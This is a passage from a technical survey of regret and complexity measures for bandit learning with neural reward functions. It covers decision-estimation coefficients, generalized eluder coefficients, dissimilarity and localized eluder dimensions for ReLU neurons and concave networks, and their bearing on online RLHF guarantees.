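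More recent work has mostly changed other parts of the theory. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) defines a DEC for learners that do not estimate a full model, combining two kinds of information gain. It is at most the earlier "optimistic" DEC and sometimes arbitrarily smaller. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) gives lower bounds on the loss that an algorithm exceeds with a stated probability. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) treats problems in which the learner sees a context before acting. It defines a related coefficient that works with estimates fitted to a fixed dataset and replaces the Hellinger term with a penalty for covering the competing actions poorly. The exact role of the estimation factor still seems to be unknown for non-convex classes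 such as neural networks.

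## Neural rewards whose decision-estimation coefficient is small

The threshold neuron has an exponential DEC because nearly every action returns zero reward, whatever the weights are. Other neural rewards are informative even at actions far from the best one, and some of these have a small DEC despite an exponential eluder dimension. The zero-threshold neuron is the simplest example, and bounding its DEC takes only a few lines.

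### The neuron without a threshold

Let θ be the unknown unit weight vector and let the learner play any unit vector a, with mean reward relu(⟨θ,a⟩). The best action is θ itself, with reward 1. We use the squared-error DEC, which replaces the squared Hellinger distance with the squared difference of mean rewards. When observed rewards are between 0 and 1, the squared difference is at most the squared Hellinger distance, so an upper bound on the squared-error DEC is also an upper bound on the original DEC.

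Suppose first that the reference model is a neuron in the class, with unit weight vector θ̄. The learner plays θ̄ with probability 1 − α. With probability α it explores by picking one of the 2d vectors ±e₁, …, ±e_d at random, where e_i is the i-th coordinate direction.

The regret of playing θ̄ is 1 − relu(⟨θ,θ̄⟩). Since relu(z) ≥ z and both vectors have length 1, this is at most

1 − ⟨θ,θ̄⟩ = ‖θ − θ̄‖²/2.

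The regret of an exploring action is at most 1.

For the information, let u_i be the difference between the true and the reference reward at e_i, and let w_i be the same difference at −e_i. The identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z gives u_i − w_i = θ_i − θ̄_i. Also u_i² + w_i² ≥ (u_i − w_i)²/2 for any two numbers. Averaging over the 2d exploring actions, the expected squared difference is

(1/2d) · Σ_i (u_i² + w_i²) ≥ ‖θ − θ̄‖²/(4d).

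Putting the pieces together, and ignoring the information from the greedy action, the value of the game is at most

α + ‖θ − θ̄‖² · ( 1/2 − γα/(4d) ).

With α = 2d/γ the bracket is zero. This choice is a probability when γ ≥ 2d, and then

dec_γ ≤ 2d/γ.

For linear rewards, Foster and colleagues give the bound d/(4γ), so removing the negative half of a linear reward increases this bound by at most a constant factor. This is because, by the identity, playing e_i and −e_i and subtracting the second reward from the first gives a noisy but unbiased measurement of θ_i, as in a linear problem.

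The threshold neuron showed that a bound over references from the class alone can be misleading, so we should check mixtures. Let f̄ be any reference reward and let m be the vector with coordinates f̄(e_i) − f̄(−e_i). If f̄ is a mixture of neurons, m is their average weight vector, which is usually shorter than 1. The information bound holds as before with m in place of θ̄. The learner now exploits by playing m rescaled to unit length. If the angle φ between θ and m is acute, the regret is 1 − cos φ, which is at most sin²φ. That is the squared distance from θ to the line through m, so it is at most ‖θ − m‖². If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the regret is 1 and ‖θ − m‖ is at least 1. In both cases the regret is at most ‖θ − m‖², twice the earlier bound, and the same calculation with α = 4d/γ gives

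dec_γ ≤ 4d/γ for every reference and every γ ≥ 4d.

An estimator can therefore average over neurons with a total error of about d times a logarithmic factor, which gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 768 and a cover at scale 10⁻⁴, this bound becomes informative after about 90 million rounds. The bound for optimistic learning becomes informative only after vastly more rounds, because it depends on the class's exponential eluder dimension.

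The proof uses the fact that θ has unit length. If weight vectors can be short, the squared distance between two of them can be far smaller than the regret from confusing them. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length r have squared distance 2r², but playing the best action for one when the other is true gives regret r. With a near-zero reference and α = 2d/γ, the argument above gives a value of about 1/2, however large γ is. Exploring more when the estimated vector m is short fixes this. If m has length s, exploring with probability min(1, 12d/(γs)) keeps the value below 15d/γ for all weight vectors of length at most 1.

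The identity is also specific to a single neuron. For a weighted sum of neurons, f(a) − f(−a) depends only on the weighted sum of their weight vectors. For example, the sum of two neurons with weight vectors θ and −θ is |⟨θ,a⟩|, for which this difference is always zero.

### The same neurons with fewer actions

The exploring actions came in opposite pairs, and the bound can fail completely if the learner cannot play such pairs. This happens with the embedding that gave the zero-threshold neuron its exponential eluder dimension.

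We work in d + 1 dimensions and allow only the actions (v, 1)/√2, where v is a unit vector in d dimensions. The reward class is unchanged and contains all zero-threshold neurons with unit weight vectors. For every unit vector θ in d dimensions, one of these neurons acts on the permitted actions as a threshold neuron with weights θ, and its highest reward is 1/√10. The class also contains the neuron with weight vector (0, …, 0, −1), which we take as the reference because its reward is zero at every permitted action.

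If the opponent draws θ at random, the calculation for the threshold neuron shows that the squared-error DEC is at least

(1/√10)·(1 − e^(−d/8)) − (γ/10)·e^(−d/8).

For d = 160 this is above 0.2 for every γ up to about 480 million. When the learner can choose any action on the sphere, the DEC over references from the class is below one in a million at γ = 480 million. The reward functions are the same in both cases, so no measure that ignores the action set can determine whether a neural reward is easy to learn online.

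The proof works for any distribution over actions that gives a and −a equal probability, not just for the coordinate directions. The bound is then 2/(λγ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aaᵀ (1/d for the coordinate directions). In RLHF, though, the actions are embeddings of responses that the model can write, and a response may not have a counterpart with the opposite embedding. If a reward model places all its embeddings on one side of a hyperplane, as the slice above does, a layer without thresholds can behave like one with thresholds.

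### Networks that are concave in the action

Changing the sign of a neuron also changes its DEC. Consider the reward 1/2 − relu(⟨θ,a⟩ − 1/2) on the unit ball. Two such rewards differ by exactly as much as the corresponding threshold neurons, so the sphere packing still produces a long eluder sequence. But the reward is now highest outside the cap around θ, so the learner can always play a = 0 and have zero regret without learning anything. The eluder dimension counts disagreements between functions even where they don't affect the best action.

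This reward is concave in a, and concavity is enough for a polynomial DEC in general. Foster and colleagues consider all concave rewards with values in [0,1] that change by at most 1 per unit distance. They restate a theorem that Tor Lattimore proved in 2020 for bandit convex optimization, the same problem with losses in place of rewards, as the bound

dec_γ ≤ (d⁴/γ) × logarithmic factors in d, γ and the diameter of the action set,

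for every reference model, mixtures included. The star number of this class, like its eluder dimension, is exponential in d.

Concavity excludes the isolated peaks that make the threshold neuron hard. If the best action a_M earns h more than the learner's action a, then the point a fraction t of the way from a to a_M earns at least t·h more than a. Every action along the segment toward a_M therefore improves on a, though the guaranteed gain is smaller near a.

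Networks of any depth can have this property. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative and the activation is convex and non-decreasing, like ReLU, then each unit computes a convex function of the input, because non-negative sums and such activations preserve convexity. The first layer's weights can be arbitrary. The negative of the output is then concave, and if the weights are also small enough to keep the slope below 1, the DEC bound applies and does not depend on width or depth.

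The estimation part of the regret bound doesn't depend on network size either. One version of the bound uses the number of actions instead of the number of functions. In that version the opponent can choose mixtures of rewards, but this doesn't weaken the bound here because a mixture of concave rewards is concave. The logarithm of the number of actions is of order d, and the regret bound is of order d^(5/2)·√T. At d = 768, the bound falls below T only after roughly d⁵, or 2.7 × 10¹⁴, rounds.

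#### Better exponents

Lattimore's 2020 argument gives no usable algorithm. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) explains that this line of work uses information-theoretic arguments to bound regret under a known prior, then applies a duality theorem to transfer the bound to the worst case.

*Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) improves the exponent of d from 5/2 to 3/2 with a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm draws each action from a Gaussian, moving the action back into the permitted set where necessary. It estimates the slope and curvature of a smoothed version of the loss from the single observed loss, then moves the centre of the Gaussian by a Newton step. The guarantee holds even if an adversary changes the loss in every round. Fokkema and colleagues had already reached 3/2 in 2024 for a fixed reward observed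 with noise, which is the case relevant here. With this exponent, the bound at d = 768 becomes informative after about 450 million rounds, ignoring logarithms.

These regret bounds can be partly converted into bounds on the DEC. The constrained DEC bounds regret from below, so regret of order d^(3/2)·√T implies a constrained DEC of order at most d^(3/2)·ε for small ε, up to logarithmic factors. The bound d⁴/γ implies only that the constrained DEC is of order at most d²·ε.

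The exponent of d cannot fall to 1, its value for linear rewards. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, prove that regret must be at least of order d^(4/3)·√T once T exceeds d^(10/3). In their hard example, each action has two halves. The first half must be close to an unknown target u, but the reward carries information about u only when the second half nearly equals a multiple of W times the first, where W is an unknown matrix. Otherwise, a steep penalty hides the part of the reward that depends on u. The learner must therefore incur regret learning W before it can search for u efficiently. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the construction and the proof under the authors' guidance. Apart from logarithms, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of d^(1/6), about 3 at d = 768.

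If the reward is a concave function of a single inner product ⟨θ,a⟩, regret of order d√T is possible, as it is for linear rewards. *Minimax Regret for Bandit Convex Optimisation of Ridge Functions* (2021) proves this for a fixed direction θ. An earlier version also claimed this bound for directions that change from round to round, but that proof failed because averages of such functions need not depend on a single inner product. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) studies posterior sampling on rewards of this form.

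#### Concavity needs the points in between

All these results assume a convex set of actions, meaning that the learner can play any point between two actions. A finite set of responses does not allow this.

Suppose the only actions are the vectors θ₁, …, θ_N of the sphere packing, any two of which have inner product at most 1/2. For each k, define the reward

g_k(a) = min( 1/2, min over j ≠ k of (1 − ⟨θ_j,a⟩) ).

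The function g_k is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions and a constant, and it changes by at most 1 per unit distance. It equals 1/2 at θ_k and 0 at every other θ_j. On this action set, the concave class therefore contains a bandit problem with N unrelated actions, where N is about e^(d/16), and its DEC is exponential in d. Concavity alone does not keep the DEC small when the learner has to choose from a fixed list of actions. However, each g_k is a minimum over exponentially many terms, so a class of small concave networks might still avoid an exponential DEC.

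### The cost of finding a first good action

Rewards f(⟨θ,a⟩) with a known increasing function f, which statisticians call ridge functions, fall between the easy neuron and the impossible one in difficulty. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, determine for many of them how the difficulty depends on the shape of f. They assume that θ has length 1, actions lie in the unit ball, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and f satisfies f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and |f| ≤ 1.

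A random action has an inner product of only about 1/√d with θ, so the learner starts where f is close to f(0). It must first find an action whose inner product with θ is a constant such as 1/2, and the number of rounds this takes is the burn-in cost. After that, if the slope of f is bounded away from zero near 1, the problem is about as hard as a linear one and adds regret of order d√T.

Rajaraman and colleagues bound the burn-in cost from both sides by integrals over x, the inner product reached so far. Up to constants and logarithms, the upper bound is

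d² · ∫ d(x²) / S(x)², for x from 1/√d to 1/2,

where S(x) is the steepest slope that f maintains around some point y between 1/√d and x. "Around" means throughout the interval from (1−κ)y to (1+κ)y for a small constant κ. The lower bound is

d · ∫ d(x²) / f(x)², for x from √(c·log T/d) to 1/2,

where c is a constant, f is even or odd, and T is any number of rounds that suffices for the burn-in. For other functions, one replaces f(x) by the larger of |f(x)| and |f(−x)|.

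The algorithm behind the upper bound collects perpendicular directions, each with an inner product of at least 1/√d with θ. The normalized sum of k such directions has an inner product of at least √(k/d) with θ, so about d/4 of them are enough to reach 1/2. A random direction qualifies with constant probability, but testing it can take very many rounds because f may be nearly flat near zero. The algorithm therefore adds the new direction to a scaled copy of the best action found so far, and chooses the scale so that the combined inner product lies where f is steep. Each qualifying direction it finds lets the next test use a steeper part of f.

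The lower bound follows the learner's information. To find an action with inner product x, a learner needs information about θ of order d·x², and one round at inner product x supplies at most about f(x)². The largest inner product x_t that a learner can have reached after t rounds therefore obeys, roughly,

x²_{t+1} ≤ x_t² + (c/d)·f(x_t)².

Ordinary mutual information suggests this recursion but allows too large a probability of failure in each round. The proof instead uses a quantity based on the χ² divergence, for which this probability is exponentially small.

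#### Cubic and other power-law rewards

For f(x) = x³ the slope at x is 3x², and it is steepest at the current inner product. Substituting u = x², the upper integral is that of 1/(9u²) from 1/d to 1/4, or about d/9, and the burn-in cost is of order d³. The lower bound has the same order, and the best possible regret is

min( T, d³ + d√T ), up to constants and logarithms.

Regret grows linearly in T until T reaches d³, stays nearly level until about d⁴, and then grows like √T. For d = 160, these thresholds are roughly 4 million and 650 million rounds.

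For f(x) = |x|^p with p ≥ 2, the burn-in cost is of order d^p. The behaviour of f near zero determines this cost. Adding a small linear term to the cubic, as in x³ + 0.1x (suitably rescaled), lowers the cost to order d², because the slope is then bounded below from the start. The zero-threshold neuron has slope 1 at every positive x, so its burn-in cost is also at most of order d². Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound of order d√T for the later phase also applies to this neuron, so the bound 4d/γ leads to the right rate.

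When f is exactly zero up to some b > 0, the recursion never starts. For a random θ and any δ, the learner's first action has an inner product with θ below √(c·log(1/δ)/d) with probability at least 1 − δ. If f is zero up to that level, the same bound applies in later rounds, and the failure probabilities add up. Setting the level equal to b gives δ = e^(−b²d/c), so with probability at least 1/2 the learner sees no signal for e^(b²d/c)/2 rounds. This is another way to derive the hardness of the threshold neuron. If the threshold neuron instead has a leaky ReLU of slope μ on the left, the burn-in takes only on the order of d²/μ² rounds, but this advantage disappears in two-layer networks.

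If θ can be any vector in the unit ball, not just on the unit sphere, the best regret for |x|^p becomes min(T, √(d^max(2,p)·T)). For the cubic with large T, this is √(d³T), which is √d times the regret on the sphere.

Restricting the learner to a finite list of K actions does not always help either. This restriction lowers the regret for linear rewards from d√T to √(dT·log K). But for |x|^p with p ≥ 2, Rajaraman and colleagues construct lists on which the burn-in cost is still of order d^p, with K at least of order d^p but less than exponential in d. On such a list, the learner cannot combine a new direction with its best action so far.

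#### Optimism and regression oracles

Standard algorithms take more rounds than necessary on these problems. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that optimistic learning with unfavourable tie-breaking has a burn-in period of at least order d/f(1/√d)² rounds, ignoring logarithms. For |x|^p this is d^(p+1). The confidence set contains every θ whose total squared prediction error is below a limit of order d. While all actions have inner products near 1/√d, each round adds only about f(1/√d)² to the error of a wrong θ, so excluding any wrong θ takes about d/f(1/√d)² rounds. In the cubic case at d = 160, that is about 650 million rounds, compared with 4 million for the best algorithm.

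The same bound holds for algorithms that use the data only through a regression oracle, a procedure that returns estimates with a guaranteed total error. For some oracles that meet the guarantee, every such algorithm needs d^(p+1) rounds. An algorithm might need fewer rounds with a particular oracle, but proving this would require more than the error guarantee.

Estimation-to-Decisions, the algorithm that turns a small DEC into small regret, belongs to this group. Its general guarantee for the cubic therefore cannot be better than about d⁴ rounds, although d³ rounds are enough. This is an example of the gap that the estimation factor leaves between the DEC's upper and lower bounds. The DEC still separates rewards that need polynomially many rounds from those that need exponentially many, but the power of d it gives may be too high by one.

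The gap between the upper and lower bounds remains open even for a single neuron. The upper integral contains the slope of f, while the lower one contains its value. For linear rewards, the lower integral gives only d, but the correct value is d². Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is essentially right. They also leave open the case of a sum of ridge functions with different directions, which is the form of a two-layer network.

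### Settling for a local maximum

For two-layer networks, Dong and colleagues seek an approximate local maximum rather than the best action. At such a point, the gradient of the reward has length at most ε_g and no direction has upward curvature above ε_h. Their local regret compares the learner with the approximate local maximum that has the lowest reward.

The ViOlin algorithm fits a model online and plays the action with the highest predicted reward, without any bonus for uncertainty. Such a learner can get stuck at one action if its model is accurate there but wrong elsewhere. ViOlin therefore also trains the model to predict the gradient and curvature of the true reward at the previous action, along random directions. It measures these by playing several actions very close together and comparing their rewards. If the previous action was not near a local maximum, an accurate model predicts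 a direction of improvement, and the next action moves that way. The number of random directions does not grow with d, because the algorithm only has to check the size of the gradient error.

For two-layer networks with bounded weights, Dong and colleagues prove that the local regret is at most of order ε^(−2)·T^(3/4), where ε is the permitted gradient size. This bound depends on the dimension only logarithmically. At ε = 0.1, it becomes informative after about 10⁸ rounds, ignoring constants. If the reward is also concave in the action, every local maximum is global and the ordinary regret is of order T^(7/8). The d^(3/2)·√T bound for concave rewards is smaller once T exceeds d⁴, and it also holds with noisy rewards.

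The result requires an activation with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU, and a reward that includes a penalty of ‖a‖²/2. It also requires noiseless rewards, because the algorithm divides tiny differences between rewards by tiny distances. Dong and colleagues give a noisy case in which every algorithm needs at least √d steps to find a local maximum, so a bound independent of d is impossible there. Human comparisons are very noisy, so a procedure that depends on exact differences between nearly identical responses could not use them.

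A local maximum may also be worthless. For a smoothed threshold neuron without the penalty, every action in the flat region outside the cap has zero gradient and zero curvature, so it counts as a local maximum with reward zero. The guarantee holds for this neuron because any action in that region satisfies it.

Later positive results still concern the global optimum, but they hold only for restricted classes of rewards. The burn-in bounds cover a single neuron with a suitable slope, and the results on bandit convex optimization cover concave networks of any depth.

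## The generalized eluder coefficient on the same neurons

Estimation-to-Decisions, the algorithm behind the DEC bounds, must solve a game over the whole reward class in every round. The generalized eluder coefficient (GEC) applies to simpler algorithms, which fit a reward function to the past data and play the action that maximizes it. The GEC is defined similarly to the eluder dimension but excludes most of the disagreements between functions that make the eluder dimension of a neuron exponential.

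### The definition

*GEC*, by Han Zhong, Wei Xiong and colleagues, covers reinforcement learning in general, where each round consists of H actions with observations in between. A hypothesis f is a guess at how the environment behaves. If f were true, some policy π_f would be optimal, with value V_f. The actual value of π_f is V^(π_f), and the prediction error of f is V_f − V^(π_f).

The definition also needs a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits an observation, and a rule π_exp(f,h) for how the learner collects data about step h once it has chosen f. The GEC is the smallest k ≥ 0 such that every sequence of hypotheses f₁, …, f_T satisfies

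Σ_t ( V_{f_t} − V^(π_{f_t}) ) ≤ √( k · Σ_h Σ_t Σ_{s<t} E_{π_exp(f_s,h)}[ ℓ_{f_s}(f_t, ξ_h) ] ) + 2√(kHT) + εHT,

where ξ_h stands for the data from step h. The last two terms are the burn-in cost. One usually takes ε = 1/(HT), so that the final term is 1, and we drop it below.

For a bandit, H is 1 and a hypothesis is a reward function. Let a_t be the action with the highest value under f_t. The learner plays a_t both to earn reward and to collect data, and the loss is the squared difference from the true mean reward. The condition becomes

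Σ_t ( f_t(a_t) − f\*(a_t) ) ≤ √( k · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} ( f_t(a_s) − f\*(a_s) )² ) + 2√(kT).

The left side measures how much each f_t overestimates the reward of its own best action, and the right side measures the error of f_t on the best actions of all earlier hypotheses. A small k means that hypotheses that fit the earlier actions well cannot keep overestimating the rewards of their own best actions. As with the eluder dimension, we take the worst case over the true function f\* in the class.

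The regret bound uses two properties that upper-confidence-bound learning has with high probability. By optimism, the regret of round t is at most f_t(a_t) − f\*(a_t), and the error on past data, Σ_{s<t} ( f_t(a_s) − f\*(a_s) )², never exceeds a limit β² of order log(|F|/δ). Summing over rounds and inserting the definition gives

Regret ≤ √( k·T·β² ) + 2√(kT) = (β + 2)·√(kT).

This is the earlier bound for optimistic learning, with k in place of the eluder dimension. Both bounds apply to the same algorithm, so wherever k is smaller than the eluder dimension, the earlier bound overstated the regret.

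Posterior sampling may draw a function whose maximum is too low, so it is not optimistic on its own. *GEC* corrects this with a prior that favours hypotheses with high predicted values, and proves regret of order √(k·H·T·log |F|) for a finite class. Neurons with unit-length weights all have the same maximum, so this prior has no effect on our test classes. For the same reason, optimism lets the learner play the best action of any neuron that still fits the data.

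### Which disagreements count

The eluder dimension allows any function in the class to disagree with the truth at any action. The GEC requires each action in the sequence to be the best action of some hypothesis, and that same hypothesis must be the function that disagrees with the truth there.

An older measure, the Bellman eluder dimension of Jin and colleagues (2021), imposes only the restriction on actions. In a bandit, it is the eluder dimension for sequences of best actions. *GEC* proves that the GEC is at most 2·H·log T times the Bellman eluder dimension. If the learner has to collect data with uniformly random actions, this bound is multiplied by the number of actions.

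For our neurons, the restriction on actions rules out no actions, because every unit vector a is the best action of the neuron with weights a. The Bellman eluder dimension therefore equals the eluder dimension, which is exponential for both neurons, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the GEC. The GEC can still be small for the zero-threshold neuron because of the restriction on functions.

The DEC also differs from the GEC in that it concerns a single round and lets the learner choose the most informative actions. The GEC concerns a learner who always plays the best action under its current hypothesis, and it compares that hypothesis with the data the learner has already collected. An informative action that is never best does not help, because this learner never plays it.

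Take the earlier example with A actions and A reward functions, in which function i assigns 1 to action i and 1/2 to the others, and add log₂A actions. Under function i, the j-th new action has reward 1/2 if the j-th binary digit of i is 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner can now identify i by playing each new action a few dozen times. But action i is still the best action under function i, so the new actions don't enter the GEC. Each wrong function overrates its own action by 1/2 and perfectly fits the data from the other wrong functions' actions, which makes the GEC at least (A−1)/16. So there can be no general lower bound on regret in terms of the GEC. A large GEC, like a large eluder dimension, shows only that one way of analysing optimistic learning fails.

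### The threshold neuron

The sphere packing satisfies both restrictions. With θ₀ as the truth, the neurons with weights θ₁, …, θ_N each overrate their own best action by 1/2 and agree with the truth at all the earlier ones. With T = N, all errors on past data vanish and the condition reads

N/2 ≤ 2√(kN), so k ≥ N/16.

This is about 1,400 for d = 160 and 4 × 10¹⁹ for d = 768. Repeating the sequence many times raises the lower bound towards 2N, because each neuron then has errors only at its own earlier uses. As with the DEC, the bound also holds for any architecture that can compute all the threshold neurons, if the learner may play every direction.

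The lower bound on regret already implied exponential growth. The calculation shows that this growth comes from the burn-in term, which alone has to account for N rounds of error.

### The neuron without a threshold

The long eluder sequence for the zero-threshold neuron violates the restriction on functions. It pairs the action (θ_i, 1)/√2 with the neuron whose weights are (θ_i, −1/2)/√(5/4). These unit vectors have inner product 1/√10, so they are about 72 degrees apart. The neuron therefore disagrees with the truth far from its own best action, and such disagreements do not count toward the GEC.

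#### Hypotheses that point away from the truth

Suppose first that every hypothesis θ_t is at least 90 degrees from the true weight vector θ\*. Each hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 at its best action θ_t, where the true reward is 0. Each prediction error is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the errors add up to T. At an earlier action θ_s the true reward is also 0, and the hypothesis predicts relu(x), where x = ⟨θ_s,θ_t⟩. The GEC could be large only if there were many unit vectors that hardly ever point towards one another.

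To show that we cannot, we average over all T² ordered pairs of hypotheses, including each hypothesis paired with itself. Let x⁺ = relu(x) and x⁻ = relu(−x), and let q be the average of (x⁺)².

1. The average of x² is at least 1/d. This is the Welch inequality. It holds because the matrix of inner products has trace T and rank at most d, so its squared entries add up to at least T²/d.
2. The sum of all the inner products equals ‖Σ_t θ_t‖², which cannot be negative. The average of x⁻ is therefore at most the average of x⁺, which is at most √q.
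3. Since x⁻ is at most 1, the average of (x⁻)² is at most the average of x⁻, and hence at most √q.

Adding the positive and negative parts gives 1/d ≤ q + √q ≤ 2√q, so q ≥ 1/(4d²).

Now let S be the summed squared error on past data. The T pairs of a hypothesis with itself contribute 1 each, so T²q = T + 2S and

8d²·S ≥ T² − 4d²·T.

For T ≥ 4d², the square root of the right-hand side is at least T − 4d², and the burn-in term makes up the remaining 4d². For smaller T, the burn-in term is enough on its own. The definition therefore holds with k = 8d².

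The exponent of d can be reduced further. The sum of the cubes x³ is also the squared length of the sum of the tensors θ_t⊗θ_t⊗θ_t, so the average of (x⁻)³ is at most the average of (x⁺)³, which is at most q. Together with step 2 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this bounds the average of (x⁻)² by q^(3/4) instead of √q. The same steps then give k = 2·(2d)^(4/3), which is about 35,000 for d = 768, compared with 4.7 million for 8d². The exponent cannot fall below 1, because k must be at least about 4(d−1) when θ\* is the first coordinate direction and the hypotheses run repeatedly through the other directions ±e₂, …, ±e_d.

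#### Hypotheses in general position

The argument so far does not cover hypotheses that point partly towards θ\*. In that case the true rewards at past actions are no longer zero, and a hypothesis can match them without being close to θ\*. A longer argument still gives a polynomial bound, though with a poor exponent.

Any two hypotheses within 45 degrees of θ\* have a non-negative inner product, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The standard argument for linear rewards therefore gives a bound of order d·log T for this part of the class.

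We sort the remaining hypotheses into narrow bins by the true reward at their best actions. The true rewards in each bin are close to some value r ≤ 1/√2, so the errors on past data are small only if relu(x) is close to r for most pairs in the bin. Let v be the average of (relu(x) − r)² over all pairs in the bin. The matrix with entries x − r has rank at most d + 1, and its diagonal entries are at least 1 − 1/√2, so the average of (x − r)² is at least 1/(12(d+1)). Since x − r and relu(x) − r differ only by x⁻, the sum of v and the average of x⁻ is at least 1/(24(d+1)).

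Two bounds limit the average of x⁻:

- It is at most the average of x⁺, by step 2 above, and so at most r + √v.
- It is at most the fraction of pairs with negative x. Each of these pairs contributes r² to v, so the fraction is at most v/r².

For any r, the smaller of these bounds is at most 2v^(1/3), so v is at least of order 1/d³. Bins of width d^(−3/2), up to a constant, are narrow enough for this lower bound to carry over to the actual errors. This width gives about d^(3/2) bins, and spreading the hypotheses evenly over them lowers the total error by at most that factor. The GEC of the zero-threshold neuron is therefore at most of order d^(9/2), plus the term of order d·log T from the nearby hypotheses.

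The constants in this bound are so large that it exceeds 10²² at d = 768, which is useless as a number of rounds, so the argument establishes only the growth rate. That rate is enough to separate the GEC from the Bellman eluder dimension, which is exponential for the same neuron. It also shows that ordinary optimistic learning needs only polynomially many rounds, although its eluder bound is exponential. The DEC bound of 4d/γ gives a much better rate for this neuron, but for a different algorithm.

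#### The slice again

As with the DEC, the result changes if the learner may play only the actions (v, 1)/√2, with v a unit vector in d dimensions. The best permitted action for the neuron with weights (θ_i, −1/2)/√(5/4) is then (θ_i, 1)/√2, the action paired with it in the long eluder sequence. The sequence therefore satisfies both restrictions, with prediction errors of 1/√10, and the GEC is at least N/40. Removing a neuron's true best action from the permitted actions can thus make its prediction error at another action count toward the GEC.

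### The dissimilarity dimension

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, define a measure that also considers functions only near their own best actions. Let α be the reward the learner aims for, normally the highest true reward. The dissimilarity dimension at scale ε is the largest m for which there are functions f₁, …, f_m, actions a₁, …, a_m and a number c ≤ α − ε such that

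f_i(a_i) ≥ α for every i, and |f_j(a_i) − c| ≤ ε/√m for all i < j.

Each function takes a value of at least α at its own action, where all later functions take values of only about c. The learner fits the past rewards by least squares, using only functions whose maximum is at least α, and plays the action that maximizes the fitted function. If α is unknown, the learner can use the optimistic algorithm instead.

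Brukhim and colleagues show that the regret is at most 1 + 12·m^(5/4)·√(C·T), where C is roughly the estimation complexity and m is the largest dimension over scales of at least 1/T. Their proof groups the learner's bad actions by true reward and draws a graph on each group, joining two actions if they satisfy the conditions above. A small fitting error forces the graph to have many edges. The dimension limits the size of any set of actions that are all joined to one another. By Turán's theorem, this limits the number of edges and therefore the number of bad actions.

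The dissimilarity dimension is at most 9 times the eluder dimension at a slightly different scale, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. In an example of such a gap, the actions form a circle. Each function is linear on one half of the circle, where it reaches its maximum of 1. On the other half, which is open, the function is zero except at N points, where it takes the values +ε or −ε in any combination. These N points make the eluder dimension at least N. No function has its best action on the open half, so the dissimilarity dimension depends only on the linear part and is at most 16. For linear rewards in d dimensions, the dissimilarity dimension is at most 4d + 3 at every scale, while the known bound on the eluder dimension also grows with log(1/ε).

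The threshold neuron's dimension is still exponential in d. Brukhim and colleagues prove that it is at most of order ε^(−d/2) for thresholds b between 0 and 1 − ε, ignoring factors C^d, and at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2) at b = 1 − ε. This lower bound is only 1 for ε = 1/2, but the sphere packing satisfies the definition with α = 1/2 and c = 0, so the dimension is at least N + 1.

Their theorem assumes a positive threshold. For the zero-threshold neuron with unit-length weights, α is 1 and each a_i must equal the weight vector θ_i. If c is larger than ε/√m, all the inner products are positive and the linear bound applies, which gives m ≤ 2d + 1. If c is smaller, relu(⟨θ_i,θ_j⟩) is at most about 2/√m for every pair. The average q from the GEC calculation is then at most 5/m, and since q is at least (2d)^(−4/3) for any unit vectors,

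m ≤ 5·(2d)^(4/3).

This covers every case and needs no bins, because the definition requires the values f_j(a_i) to cluster around one number. At d = 768 the bound on m is about 89,000. However, the regret bound contains a power of 5/4, so with an estimation complexity of about 4,000 it falls below T only after roughly 10¹⁸ rounds.

### The localized eluder dimension

In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) restrict the scale of the disagreements rather than restricting the actions. They want first-order regret bounds, which shrink when the best action has a low cost, and they show that the usual eluder dimension is an obstacle to getting them.

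The global and localized dimensions use the expected excess loss instead of the squared difference. This is the amount by which a function's expected loss at an action exceeds that of the true function. A sequence is an eluder sequence at level ω if, at each position, some function has total excess loss of at most ω on the earlier actions and more than ω on the new one. The global dimension allows every level ω ≥ ε, while the localized dimension also caps ω at an upper limit σ.

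This limit matters when rewards or costs are a sigmoid of ⟨θ,a⟩ with ‖θ‖ ≤ S. Bakhtiari and colleagues construct problems whose global dimension is at least (d−1)/(4S)·e^(S/4300), for whole numbers S from 4 to d − 1. This bound is exponential in S, but the constant 4300 makes it weak unless S is very large. Once σ is below about e^(−S)/12, the localized dimension is only of order d·log(1 + S²/ε). The leading term of the regret bound then has no factor of e^S. That factor appears instead in an additive term that grows only logarithmically with T.

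These results for sigmoids and similar functions require a slope bounded away from zero, so they do not cover ReLU. The limit on the scale would not help with our neurons either. In both long eluder sequences the error on earlier actions is exactly zero, so with squared error the threshold neuron's sequence counts at every level below 1/4, and the zero-threshold neuron's sequence counts at every level below 1/10. The localized dimension is therefore at least N for both neurons, however small σ is, so unlike the GEC it does not separate them.

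The 2026 text corrects a version published at NeurIPS in 2025, which localized the class to functions close to the truth. That version had to add the number of rounds in which the learner's function lay outside this neighbourhood. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out that the 2025 proof counted only rounds in which the function was wrong at the action played. A function can be accurate at that action and wrong elsewhere, and the number of such rounds can grow linearly with T. For comparison feedback, they build the local slope of the sigmoid into the definition of the dimension. They bound this dimension for linear and kernel rewards, but for neural rewards they report only an experiment with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds.

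### Guarantees for RLHF

Two papers on online RLHF state guarantees through a version of the GEC for comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They add a term that favours reward functions with a high maximum, as optimism requires. Their regret bound is of order

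√( k · e^(2R) · T · log(|Π|/δ) ),

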